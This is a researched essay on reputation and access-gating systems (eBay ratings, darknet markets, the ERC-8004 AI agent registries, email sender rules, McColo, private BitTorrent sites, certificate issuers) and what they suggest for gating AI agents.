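Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1 percent more to the established name, or about $1.20 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. This estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1 to 19 percent. Some of the premium may also have come from Swanson's old customers. People who had rated him before the experiment made up 17 percent of bidders on the established name's lots, compared with 11 percent on the new names' lots. The established name also sold 63 percent of its lots, compared with 56 percent for the new names.

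Swanson gave the same service under every name, so the experiment shows how buyers treat a name but not how sellers respond. It does suggest roughly how much a cheat would lose by starting again under a new name. If a seller kept 15 dollars and shipped nothing, the lost premium would exceed the theft after about a dozen sales. Swanson's new names collected between 5 and 17 positive ratings each, and their prices showed no sign of catching up. Cheating once would therefore lose money for a dealer who sold a dozen lots a week, but it might not for someone who was only clearing out an attic.

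However, a single theft would not have forced Swanson to start again. The score eBay displayed was the number of users who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones, so one more complaint would have lowered a score of over 2,000 by one.

Complaints apparently did little harm even to new sellers. Resnick and colleagues bought postcards from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying the cards were in worse condition than described or not as described. In 35 further pairs of lots, the accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and the others sold 16, with no measurable difference in what buyers would pay. The test was too small to rule out a modest effect. Buyers would have had good reason to be wary, because in earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record received a neutral or negative rating in 0.7 percent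 of their sales, compared with 2.5 percent for those with one previous neutral or negative rating.

Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score on the auction page and never opened the detailed record. They cite evidence that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying a percentage next to the score in 2003, even though the information was already public.

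### After the first bad rating

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that sales grew by 5 percent a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. If those rates lasted for four weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would end up with about 72 instead of 122.

This is a substantial penalty, but sellers did not seem to respond by taking more care. Later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. Cabral and Hortacsu's 2004 draft of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* suggests that sellers make less effort after the first bad rating because their reputation has already fallen. If so, fear of a first bad rating may keep a seller honest, but a seller who has received one has less to lose from further misconduct. The faster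 ratings could also have other causes, such as a bad supplier who causes several complaints in a row, or buyers who are more willing to criticise a seller others have already criticised.

Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a good reputation before they left, the temptation that Gatta and colleagues modelled. But a business that is failing for other reasons may also ship late and then close. The records also don't show whether a seller who left came back, since eBay let people register again with a score of zero.

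Sellers could also raise their scores without selling anything. eBay added together the ratings people earned as buyers and as sellers, so a newcomer could build up a record by paying for small purchases. The 2004 draft calls this buying a reputation. Separate records for each kind of work, as *AgentReputation* proposes for AI agents, would prevent this.

### Why buyers kept quiet

eBay's ratings were much better than its buyers' experiences. An early study found that sellers received negative ratings only 1 percent of the time. Yet one estimate cited by Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, is that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 percent of transactions.

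Fear of retaliation is part of the explanation. eBay published each rating immediately, so a seller could wait to see the buyer's rating before leaving one. Bolton and colleagues examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. Sellers left a rating 87 percent of the time if the buyer had already left one, and 51 percent if not. When both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating, the seller rated second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers who answered a negative rating with one of their own did so after a median of about 18 hours. About 65 percent of users had both bought and sold, so a retaliatory rating could damage a buyer's own business.

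Sellers often promised a good rating in return for one, which put many successful trades on record. Stopping sellers from seeing a buyer's rating before leaving their own could prevent retaliation, but it could also reduce this benefit. Bolton and colleagues therefore compared two changes that eBay could make to its system. The first would hide both ratings until both sides had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The second would keep the old ratings and let buyers add a separate, more detailed rating of the seller, who could not trace it to a buyer and retaliate.

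RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, had already switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the ratings buyers and programmers gave each other then fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings. On MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, which also hid ratings, buyers gave neutral, negative or later withdrawn ratings in 19 percent of cases, compared with 1.4 percent on eBay in the United States. Brazilian buyers may also have had more to complain about, so hidden ratings may not explain the difference.

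Bolton and colleagues tested whether better rating systems would change sellers' behavior in a laboratory market with 192 students. Three buyers bid for an item, the winner paid, and the seller then chose what quality to deliver, from 0 to 100 percent, saving money by delivering lower quality. With eBay's old rating system, the market achieved 47 percent of the possible gains from trade. Adding the separate buyer rating increased those gains by 27 percent, to roughly 60 percent of what was possible. Sellers delivered higher quality, and buyers paid more. Hidden ratings increased the gains by 16 percent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

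The higher quality came mostly from sellers behaving better. The experimenters assigned the roles, so bad sellers could not leave, and about 95 percent of auctions in the first 50 rounds ended in a sale. But under all three systems, quality fell towards zero in the last of the 60 rounds, when sellers had almost no future sales to protect.

eBay introduced the separate buyer rating in 2007, and in 2008 it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings at all. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl studied the 2008 change and found that buyers became more satisfied while sellers did not leave at a higher rate, which suggests that existing sellers improved. Other economists attribute much of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or losing business.

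Many dissatisfied buyers also leave no rating, even when they have no reason to fear retaliation. To account for this, Nosko and Tadelis, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, measure seller quality by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's transactions, including unrated ones. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive no negative ratings, but one gets 80 positive ratings and the other gets 50. Both have a public record of 100 percent positive ratings, but their scores on the new measure are 80 and 50 percent.

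Nosko and Tadelis then changed eBay's search results so that some buyers saw more of the sellers who did well on this measure. According to Chicago Booth, those buyers were significantly more likely to buy on eBay again than a control group. Sellers could not see the measure, so the gain came from sending buyers to better sellers, not from deterring cheating. If eBay published the measure, sellers would have a reason to pester satisfied buyers for ratings, and the absence of a rating would become less informative.

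The experiment also shows why a marketplace might want to run a gate itself. A buyer who has one bad purchase may blame eBay and stop buying from any seller there. The seller who cheated that buyer bears only part of the loss, so its own reputation gives it too little reason to be honest.

Even truthful ratings take time to become useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) note that it is still unclear how many transactions a record needs before it shows what kind of seller someone is. In a network that gates access by reputation, that number would determine how long an honest newcomer waits for full access.

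### Kind ratings and bought ones

Ratings can also become less informative because raters are kind. Filippas, Horton and Golden studied an online labour market where employers' public ratings of workers rose over the years until most were close to the maximum. Employers did not want to harm the people they had hired, and as average ratings rose, anything less than top marks did more harm. Employers were more critical when the site also asked them for private ratings that workers would not see. Those private ratings started to rise too when the site began showing summaries of them to other employers.

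Considerate raters may be less willing to give a bad rating when the penalty is more severe, which is a difficult problem for a gate that uses ratings to restrict access. AI agents might not share this reluctance, but in the RepuNet experiment about 90 percent of the agents' gossip in one situation was positive. Automatic records of late payments or failed deliveries would avoid the problem for conduct that software can measure.

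Sellers can also pay for good reviews. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) followed about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited Amazon reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price, sometimes with a small commission. The seller's main cost was therefore the product itself, which is low for a cheap gadget.

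Average ratings and sales rose while sellers were recruiting reviewers, but most of the increase was short-lived. After sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products, as real customers discovered the products' quality. Amazon deleted many of the recruited reviews, but often too late to prevent the extra sales. A month of good ratings may be enough to make recruiting worthwhile for a seller who plans to abandon the product.

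These fake reviewers were real, separate people who had bought the products, so they would have passed both an identity check and a rule that accepts ratings only from verified customers. The customer rule would still make each fake rating more expensive.

### Drug markets without legal names

Darknet drug markets show how reputation works when traders can't sue each other. Buyers and sellers on these websites use software that hides their location, trade in cryptocurrency and know each other only by pseudonyms. The sites have seller ratings much like eBay's.

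Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin examined more than 1.5 million sales on such markets and found that buyers gave bad ratings to only a small proportion. As on eBay, bad ratings reduced sales and made sellers more likely to leave. Reputation can evidently support a great deal of trade without legal identity, but not alone, because these markets also usually hold the buyer's payment in escrow until the goods arrive.

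A seller's reputation can also outlast the market where the seller earned it. Sellers often use the same cryptographic key on several sites, so customers can check that they are dealing with the same person after one site closes. This rewards good conduct because sellers can keep a valuable name, but a seller with a bad record can leave that record behind by creating a new key.

Both sellers and market operators have used their good reputations to steal. In an exit scam, an established seller persuades customers to release payment before delivery, takes as many orders as possible and disappears. Operators can steal from everyone at once because they hold the escrow. In March 2015, ratings and escrow did not protect users of Evolution, then the leading market, when its operators shut it down and took the cryptocurrency it was holding, reportedly worth about 12 million dollars.

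Bhaskar and colleagues report that trade moved to other sites and continued to grow. Users could therefore go elsewhere when an operator cheated them, but so could sellers who had been banned from one market.

### The agent registries of 2026

eBay's first rating system, launched in 1996, let any user rate any other. Around 1999 and 2000, eBay limited ratings to people who had completed a transaction with each other. ERC-8004, the blockchain registry standard for AI agents, started without that rule. Xiong and colleagues found only one restriction in the contract's code, which stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating the agent. An owner can get around this by opening another account.

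Their study found 173,473 registered agents on three blockchains by 13 May 2026, but few seemed to offer anything:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of payment or a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
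| Ratings from accounts flagged as Sybils | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Many raters may have dealt with an agent without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also checked the payment histories of raters on Base. Only 6.2 percent had ever made the kind of transfer that an x402 payment in USDC, a dollar-linked currency, requires. The other 93.8 percent wrote nearly 95 percent of the ratings.

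The Sybil figures are less certain because Xiong and colleagues flagged raters whose accounts were first funded by a common source. Unrelated people can share a source, for example by withdrawing from the same exchange. But in the largest groups, the accounts also moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

Some of the suspicious ratings were unfavorable. For agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain. A gate that relied on the raw averages could therefore have admitted some agents too readily and turned others away unfairly.

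The average ratings often made little sense. On Base, 730 records recorded revenue in the rating field, with typical values above 1,600, while most other ratings ran from 0 to 100. The contract accepts almost any number, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero, even though it already had 1,552 ratings. For agents registered on several blockchains, scores were not significantly correlated between blockchains. They should have agreed at least roughly if they reflected a stable quality of the agent.

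To address these faults, Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use a median or trimmed average, set a fixed scale for each label, limit how much any one rater can contribute, and tie ratings to a payment or completed task. These changes would bring ERC-8004 to about where eBay was in 2000, but owners could still pay accomplices to make real purchases, as Amazon sellers did.

Independent checks of agents' work could supply better evidence than ratings. However, Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of ERC-8004's validation registry on the main networks they studied. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also left out validation because the registry did not yet contain meaningful data.

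There is no good evidence yet on whether any service refuses agents because of their ERC-8004 ratings. At least one scoring service, Helixa, ignores the registry's averages and calculates its own score for agents on Base. Xiong and colleagues did not study what happened to agents after their scores changed, so their data cannot show whether ratings affected conduct or even sales. Among the agents on Base whose payments they could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, so most had very little income to lose, even if ratings were accurate.

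## Records from networks that refuse connections

Mail servers, internet carriers, file-sharing sites and web browsers, unlike the agent registries, have refused connections over bad conduct for years. A participant with a bad record can lose access to these networks, not just some sales.

### Email senders

A mail server can deliver a message, put it in the spam folder, slow the sender down or refuse the connection. Many servers first check the sending machine's IP address against shared lists of addresses that have sent spam or should not be sending mail directly. The anti-spam organisation Spamhaus claims in *Another one bytes the dust* that its lists stop most spam from infected computers. In *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, Clayton (2009) studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. The provider's early checks, which included such a list, removed between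 32 and 56 percent of spam before any software examined the content.

Some servers also use greylisting, which temporarily rejects mail from any sender they have not seen before. An ordinary mail server tries again later, so an honest newcomer's mail arrives a little late. Spammers usually don't retry, because they lack the resources to resend thousands of messages (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009, *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet*), so their mail is not delivered. Unlike the waiting periods discussed earlier, greylisting therefore hinders a cheat more than an honest newcomer, at least until spammers find it worthwhile to retry.

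Internet addresses change hands, so receivers also score the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign). But email's original design lets anyone write any domain in the "From" line. A spammer could use a bank's domain to benefit from the bank's good record, and the complaints would count against the bank. A domain's score is of little use until receivers can tell whether a message came from that domain.

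Email has three standards for checking that a message comes from the domain it claims. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sender adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC checks that the domain the reader sees matches one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner say how receivers should handle mail that fails. A spammer can still register a domain and sign every message, but complaints will then go on the spammer's record instead of, for example, the record of a bank whose domain the spammer could otherwise have forged.

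Gmail and Yahoo made these checks a condition of access for large senders in 2024. Google's *Email sender guidelines* require SPF or DKIM from everyone. Those who send more than 5,000 messages a day need all three standards, and their marketing mail must offer one-click unsubscribing. Google also calculates daily the share of a sender's messages that recipients report as spam. Senders should keep that share below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. According to GMass, an email marketing service, Yahoo also set a limit of 0.3 percent but did not say how many messages make someone a bulk sender.

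For a company that sends 5,000 messages a day, a limit of 0.3 percent is 15 complaints. This limit should catch a careless marketer, but a rival with 15 accounts could also make the company reach it by subscribing to its newsletter and reporting every issue as spam.

Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent in 2024, so many senders had evidently changed how they sent mail. The figure does not measure how much less spam people received, though, because a spammer who starts signing messages also reduces the number of unauthenticated ones.

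Gmail may penalize a sender by limiting its sending rate, marking its messages as spam or blocking them. A rejected sender receives a code and a reason, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google's *Sender requirements & Postmaster Tools FAQ* describes dashboards where senders can see their delivery errors and spam reports. In November 2025, Gmail increased its temporary and permanent rejections, the email security firm Red Sift reported in *Gmail's enforcement ramps up* (2025).

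The threshold was still about 5,000 messages a day to personal Gmail accounts in October 2026, according to Suped's *What are the updated Google bulk sender guidelines and TLS requirements* (2025, updated October 2026). A domain that reaches the threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently, according to OneSignal's *New Google and Yahoo email updates*. A sender could escape this status by registering a new domain for a few dollars. But receivers distrust domains without a record, so marketers usually start with small volumes and increase them over several weeks.

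Receivers also reject some mail from honest senders. If a university forwards a graduate's mail, the university's server is not on the original sender's SPF list, so the message may fail authentication unless its DKIM signature survives. Receivers may also reject mail from a server run at home because they block all household IP addresses, whatever their record.

### The disconnection of McColo

In November 2008, two internet carriers disconnected McColo, a California company that rented out servers. Some customers used the servers to control botnets, networks of infected computers that can send spam without their owners' knowledge. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) attributes more than 75 percent of the world's daily spam to these botnets.

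Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years. When people complained, the company often moved the servers to new addresses instead of shutting them down, according to Hackaday's *Company shutdown causes 2/3rds drop in all spam* (2008), which summarised a Washington Post report. The newspaper then showed its findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both stopped serving it.

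Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60 percent, and Google (2009) reported a fall of 70 percent. At the British provider, Clayton found that legitimate mail stayed fairly steady while spam fell. A few days later, McColo briefly got back online through a reseller, and the botnets started sending spam again. The new carrier, Telia, cut McColo off within hours. The renewed spam makes it very likely that disconnecting McColo had caused the earlier fall.

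The effect was large but temporary. Virus Bulletin reported that spam started to rise again after two weeks. By January, Google had seen it rise 156 percent from its low, which would put it at about 77 percent of its former level. Dark Reading's *Eleven* (2009) reported that a German email firm saw a full recovery in the first week of February, while Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) dates the recovery to the second half of March. Mori and colleagues found that spam at a Japanese company was still at about half its peak more than four months later. If volume rose steadily from 30 to 100 percent of its old level over four months, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of spam.

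Mori and colleagues also followed Srizbi, a botnet that ran on an estimated 210,000 to 275,000 computers a day in April 2008. It sent between 30 and 45 percent of the Japanese company's spam before McColo's disconnection and between 2 and 8 percent in early 2009. The original version disappeared the day McColo went offline. A newer version returned about two weeks later on fewer computers, and spammers seem to have moved to other botnets. According to Spamhaus, many of McColo's control servers had themselves moved there from Atrivo, another American host that had gone offline shortly before.

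Spammers could easily find a new host, but the computers they had infected were still checking McColo's addresses for instructions. The spammers therefore had to infect new computers, which Spamhaus expected to cause a wave of malicious software. They had in effect forfeited a stake, although the computers they lost belonged to other people.

Google suggested that spammers might be running their new botnets below full capacity to avoid exposing another host. If so, the threat of disconnection restrained them a little but also encouraged them to hide. The remaining spam was also harder to catch by reputation. At the British provider, rejections due to blacklisted addresses fell by more than spam as a whole. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found reductions in 87 percent of the regions that sent spam, but the number of addresses identified as spammers kept growing.

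Any lawful customers of McColo also lost their servers. Spamhaus assumed that police investigations into the criminal ones suffered too.

### File-sharing sites that expel members

BitTorrent is a system for downloading files from other users. Seeders have the whole file and upload it, while leechers are still downloading it. Leechers have a reason to exchange pieces with each other, but they gain nothing by continuing to upload once they have the whole file. Private BitTorrent sites address this by recording how much each member uploads and downloads. If a member's ratio of uploads to downloads falls too low, the site warns them, then takes away their right to download or closes their account.

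Meulpolder, D’Acunto and colleagues, in *Public and private BitTorrent communities*, measured more than 500,000 users of five sites in late 2009:

| Site | Rule | Median download speed (kilobits per second) | Median time spent seeding | Average seeders per leecher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay | None (public) | 333 | 1.8 hours | 2.6 |
| EZTV | None (public) | 294 | 4.7 hours | 6.6 |
| TVTorrents | Uploads earn credit for downloads | 1,362 | 17.9 hours | 104.5 |
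| TorrentLeech | Overall ratio of at least 0.4 | 1,030 | 16.8 hours | 25.4 |
| PolishTracker | Overall ratio of at least 0.55 | 1,331 | 20.2 hours | 63.8 |

Members of the private sites seeded for much longer and downloaded three to five times as fast. The two sites with minimum ratios also required members to seed each file for a set time or until they had uploaded enough of it. PolishTracker's rules were stricter, but members of all three private sites seeded for similar lengths of time. Meulpolder and colleagues conclude that having such a rule matters more than its details.

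These figures compare different people, not the same people before and after a rule. All three private sites admitted members by invitation only, and some users of private sites rent dedicated machines that upload around the clock. Such people might have seeded for longer even without any threat.

*Economics of BitTorrent Communities* (Kash, Lai and colleagues, 2016) provides better evidence that members respond to the rule itself. It covers DIME, a site for concert recordings with about 110,000 members and a minimum ratio of 0.25. An unusual number of members had a ratio of almost exactly 0.25, which suggests that they uploaded just enough to stay. Many others uploaded far more than they had to, and 30 percent had a ratio of at least 1. These heavy uploaders may have been generous or may have wanted the badges and privileges that DIME gave them.

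For four days in December 2010, DIME stopped counting downloads against members. The number of active downloads was 50 to 75 percent higher than in the days that followed. Demand for files more than a week old rose by 60 to 70 percent, but demand for new files did not noticeably change. Members could normally make up for downloading a new file by uploading it to others who wanted it, which was much harder with an old one. The Christmas holidays might explain a general rise in downloads, but not why only old files became more popular. Members apparently considered how each download would affect their standing.

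The same rules can penalise people who are willing to upload. Suppose ten members each download 10 gigabytes from one another, which makes 100 gigabytes of uploads in total. If two members with fast connections upload 40 gigabytes each, the other eight can upload only 2.5 each. Their ratio is 0.25, however long they leave their computers on. They could stay on DIME, but not on a site that requires 0.7.

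In *User behaviors in private BitTorrent communities*, Jia, Chen and colleagues (2014) found this problem at CHDBits, which did require 0.7. In May 2011, 79.9 percent of its active files had nobody downloading them, so their seeders had no one to upload to. The median member had spent 1,100 days seeding and 70 days downloading, counting each file separately. How long members seeded had little relation to how much they uploaded. *Inaccuracy in Private BitTorrent Measurements* finds that site statistics usually understate the number of seeders per leecher by at least 16 to 45 percent, so the surplus of seeders may have been larger.

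Members did better by joining a download early, while many others still wanted the file. Jia and colleagues identified a group that spent more time downloading than seeding but kept their ratios just high enough to stay. These members could upload about ten times as fast as the rest, probably because they joined at the right moment. If everyone copied them, people would download files they didn't want just to protect their ratios.

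A shortage of credit can also slow down the whole site, which Tribler's *BitTorrent or BitCrunch* (2009) calls a credit squeeze. One remedy is to make downloads free for a while. During DIME's four days of free downloads, about the same number of seeders served many more downloads, so there had been spare capacity. Jia and colleagues warn that if free periods are frequent, members will wait for them, and propose automatically lowering the price of files that have too many seeders.

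Members can also fake their ratios. Wicht, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Persistent BitTorrent Trackers* that the sites rely on upload figures that users' own software reports. They propose that each recipient sign a receipt for the data instead. Signed receipts added less than 5 percent overhead in their tests. But one person with several accounts could still send data between them and sign all the receipts.

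Getting another account is harder on a site that requires an invitation. DIME let anyone register when a place was free and let each new member download 5 gigabytes before uploading anything. That allowance helped honest newcomers, but someone who kept registering under new names could take another 5 gigabytes each time. Members also lose the benefit of a good record if the site closes. When police shut down the music site OiNK in 2007, its members could not take their ratios to the sites that replaced it, many of which required an invitation.

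### Browsers and certificate issuers

A secure website sends your browser a certificate, in which an issuer vouches that the site controls its domain name. The browser accepts the certificate only if the issuer is on a list of trusted issuers. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the main lists. If all four remove an issuer, its certificates become almost useless, because visitors see a warning instead of the website.

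Browser makers can quickly stop trusting a small certificate issuer. In 2011, an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, to create false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days of the news, and it was bankrupt within a month.

Symantec, one of the largest certificate issuers, had much longer before browsers stopped trusting it. In 2015, Google discovered that Symantec had issued test certificates for Google's domains without permission. In March 2017, Google's engineers said that a wider failure of oversight affected at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec counted 127. The engineers proposed withdrawing trust in stages, and Chrome finished doing so in October 2018. Mozilla postponed the last stage in Firefox because more than 1 percent of the million most popular websites still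 used the old certificates. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements.

The delay protected websites that had done nothing wrong. Google acted faster against Entrust in 2024, after what it described as years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. It announced that Chrome would reject certificates Entrust issued after a date in November, less than five months away, but would accept older ones until they expired. Early in 2025, Entrust agreed to sell its public certificate business to Sectigo, another issuer. A gatekeeper for AI agents could similarly let an agent complete its existing contracts but refuse it new ones.

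A few browser makers can evidently force a large firm out of a market. It is less clear whether the threat makes the remaining issuers more careful, because many of Entrust's failures came after the industry had seen Symantec forced out.

### Blocked for someone else's conduct

Internet addresses are convenient for a gate because every connection has one, but many people may share an address. Mori and colleagues cite a study of Hotmail logins in which only about a quarter of addresses stayed with the same user for a week, and many changed users almost daily. A blocklist entry could therefore remain after the spammer stops using the address and block the next household that gets it.

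Users of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, are often blocked because of other people's abuse. Their traffic reaches websites through a limited number of shared exit computers, so one abusive user can get an exit blocked for everyone. In a 2016 study, Sheharbano Khattak and colleagues found that 3.67 percent of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor users from their home pages. Some sites targeted Tor itself, while others used automatic systems that had reacted to abuse from the same exit. In a 2017 study, Rachee Singh and colleagues also counted lesser obstacles, such as extra tests to prove that a visitor is human, and found that about a fifth of the top 500 sites treated Tor users worse than other visitors. Restricting the kinds of traffic an exit carried did not keep it off blocklists.

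Mobile networks and internet providers also put many customers behind one address, especially in countries with few addresses. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, reported in 2025 that these shared addresses faced rate limits about three times as often as others, although their traffic was no more likely to come from bots.

Blocking a shared address is unfair to its honest users and deters very little abuse. If thousands of people use the address, one person's conduct hardly affects whether a site blocks it, so the threat of a block gives nobody much reason to behave.

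### Comparing the gates

| Gate | Getting a new identity | Gatekeepers | Clarity of the offence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email rules | A cheap domain, then weeks of small volumes | A few large mailbox providers | Exact for authentication; complaints can be false | Error codes and dashboards; the provider decides |
| McColo | A new host within weeks, but lost control of infected computers | Two carriers, though others could reconnect it | Years of complaints before carriers acted | None beyond finding another carrier |
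| Private file-sharing sites | Often an invitation | One per site | Exact ratio, but users report the figures | A warning and time to upload more |
| Certificate issuers | Long audits and approval by browser makers | About four browser makers | Published rules and public records | Public discussion and promises to improve |
| Shared addresses | Often just another connection | Thousands of separate websites | Abuse may be clear, but not who did it | Sometimes a test to prove that the visitor is human |

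Conduct changed most clearly among senders and members who wanted to keep their identities and could see how to meet the rules. McColo's customers mainly needed a new host and found one. The cases differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered most, but easily replaced identities and shared ones both weakened the threat of refused connections.

An AI agent's identity is currently more like an email domain than a certificate issuer's place on a browser's trusted list, because almost anyone can register one. A reputation gate would therefore probably influence established operators more than those who expect to change names. The gate would also need a way to authenticate agents first, as email did with senders. The signatures that the IETF's Web Bot Auth group is developing could provide this for agents that visit websites.

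But those signatures may identify only the company or product behind an agent. Suppose ten thousand people use the same shopping agent, and one of them makes it take port data without paying. If the seller blocks the product's signature, the other users lose access for something they could not have prevented, like honest Tor users. Separate records for each operator would avoid this but would reduce privacy somewhat. A seller might also hesitate to block the most popular agent because it would lose too many customers, as browser makers hesitated over Symantec.

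The number of gatekeepers would depend on the service. There may be as many data sellers as hosting companies, while a few payment providers could have power closer to that of browser makers over certificate issuers.

An unpaid invoice would be as clear an offence as a low upload-to-download ratio, but supplying false data would be less clear. If a gate required a minimum number of completed sales, an honest agent with no customers would be in the same position as a CHDBits member with nobody to upload to.

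Agents that lose access would also need a way to regain it. Gmail tells a rejected sender which requirement it failed, and TorrentLeech gives members five days to restore their ratios. A gate for agents could likewise tell a buyer which invoice is unpaid and give it a few days to pay before other sellers refuse it.
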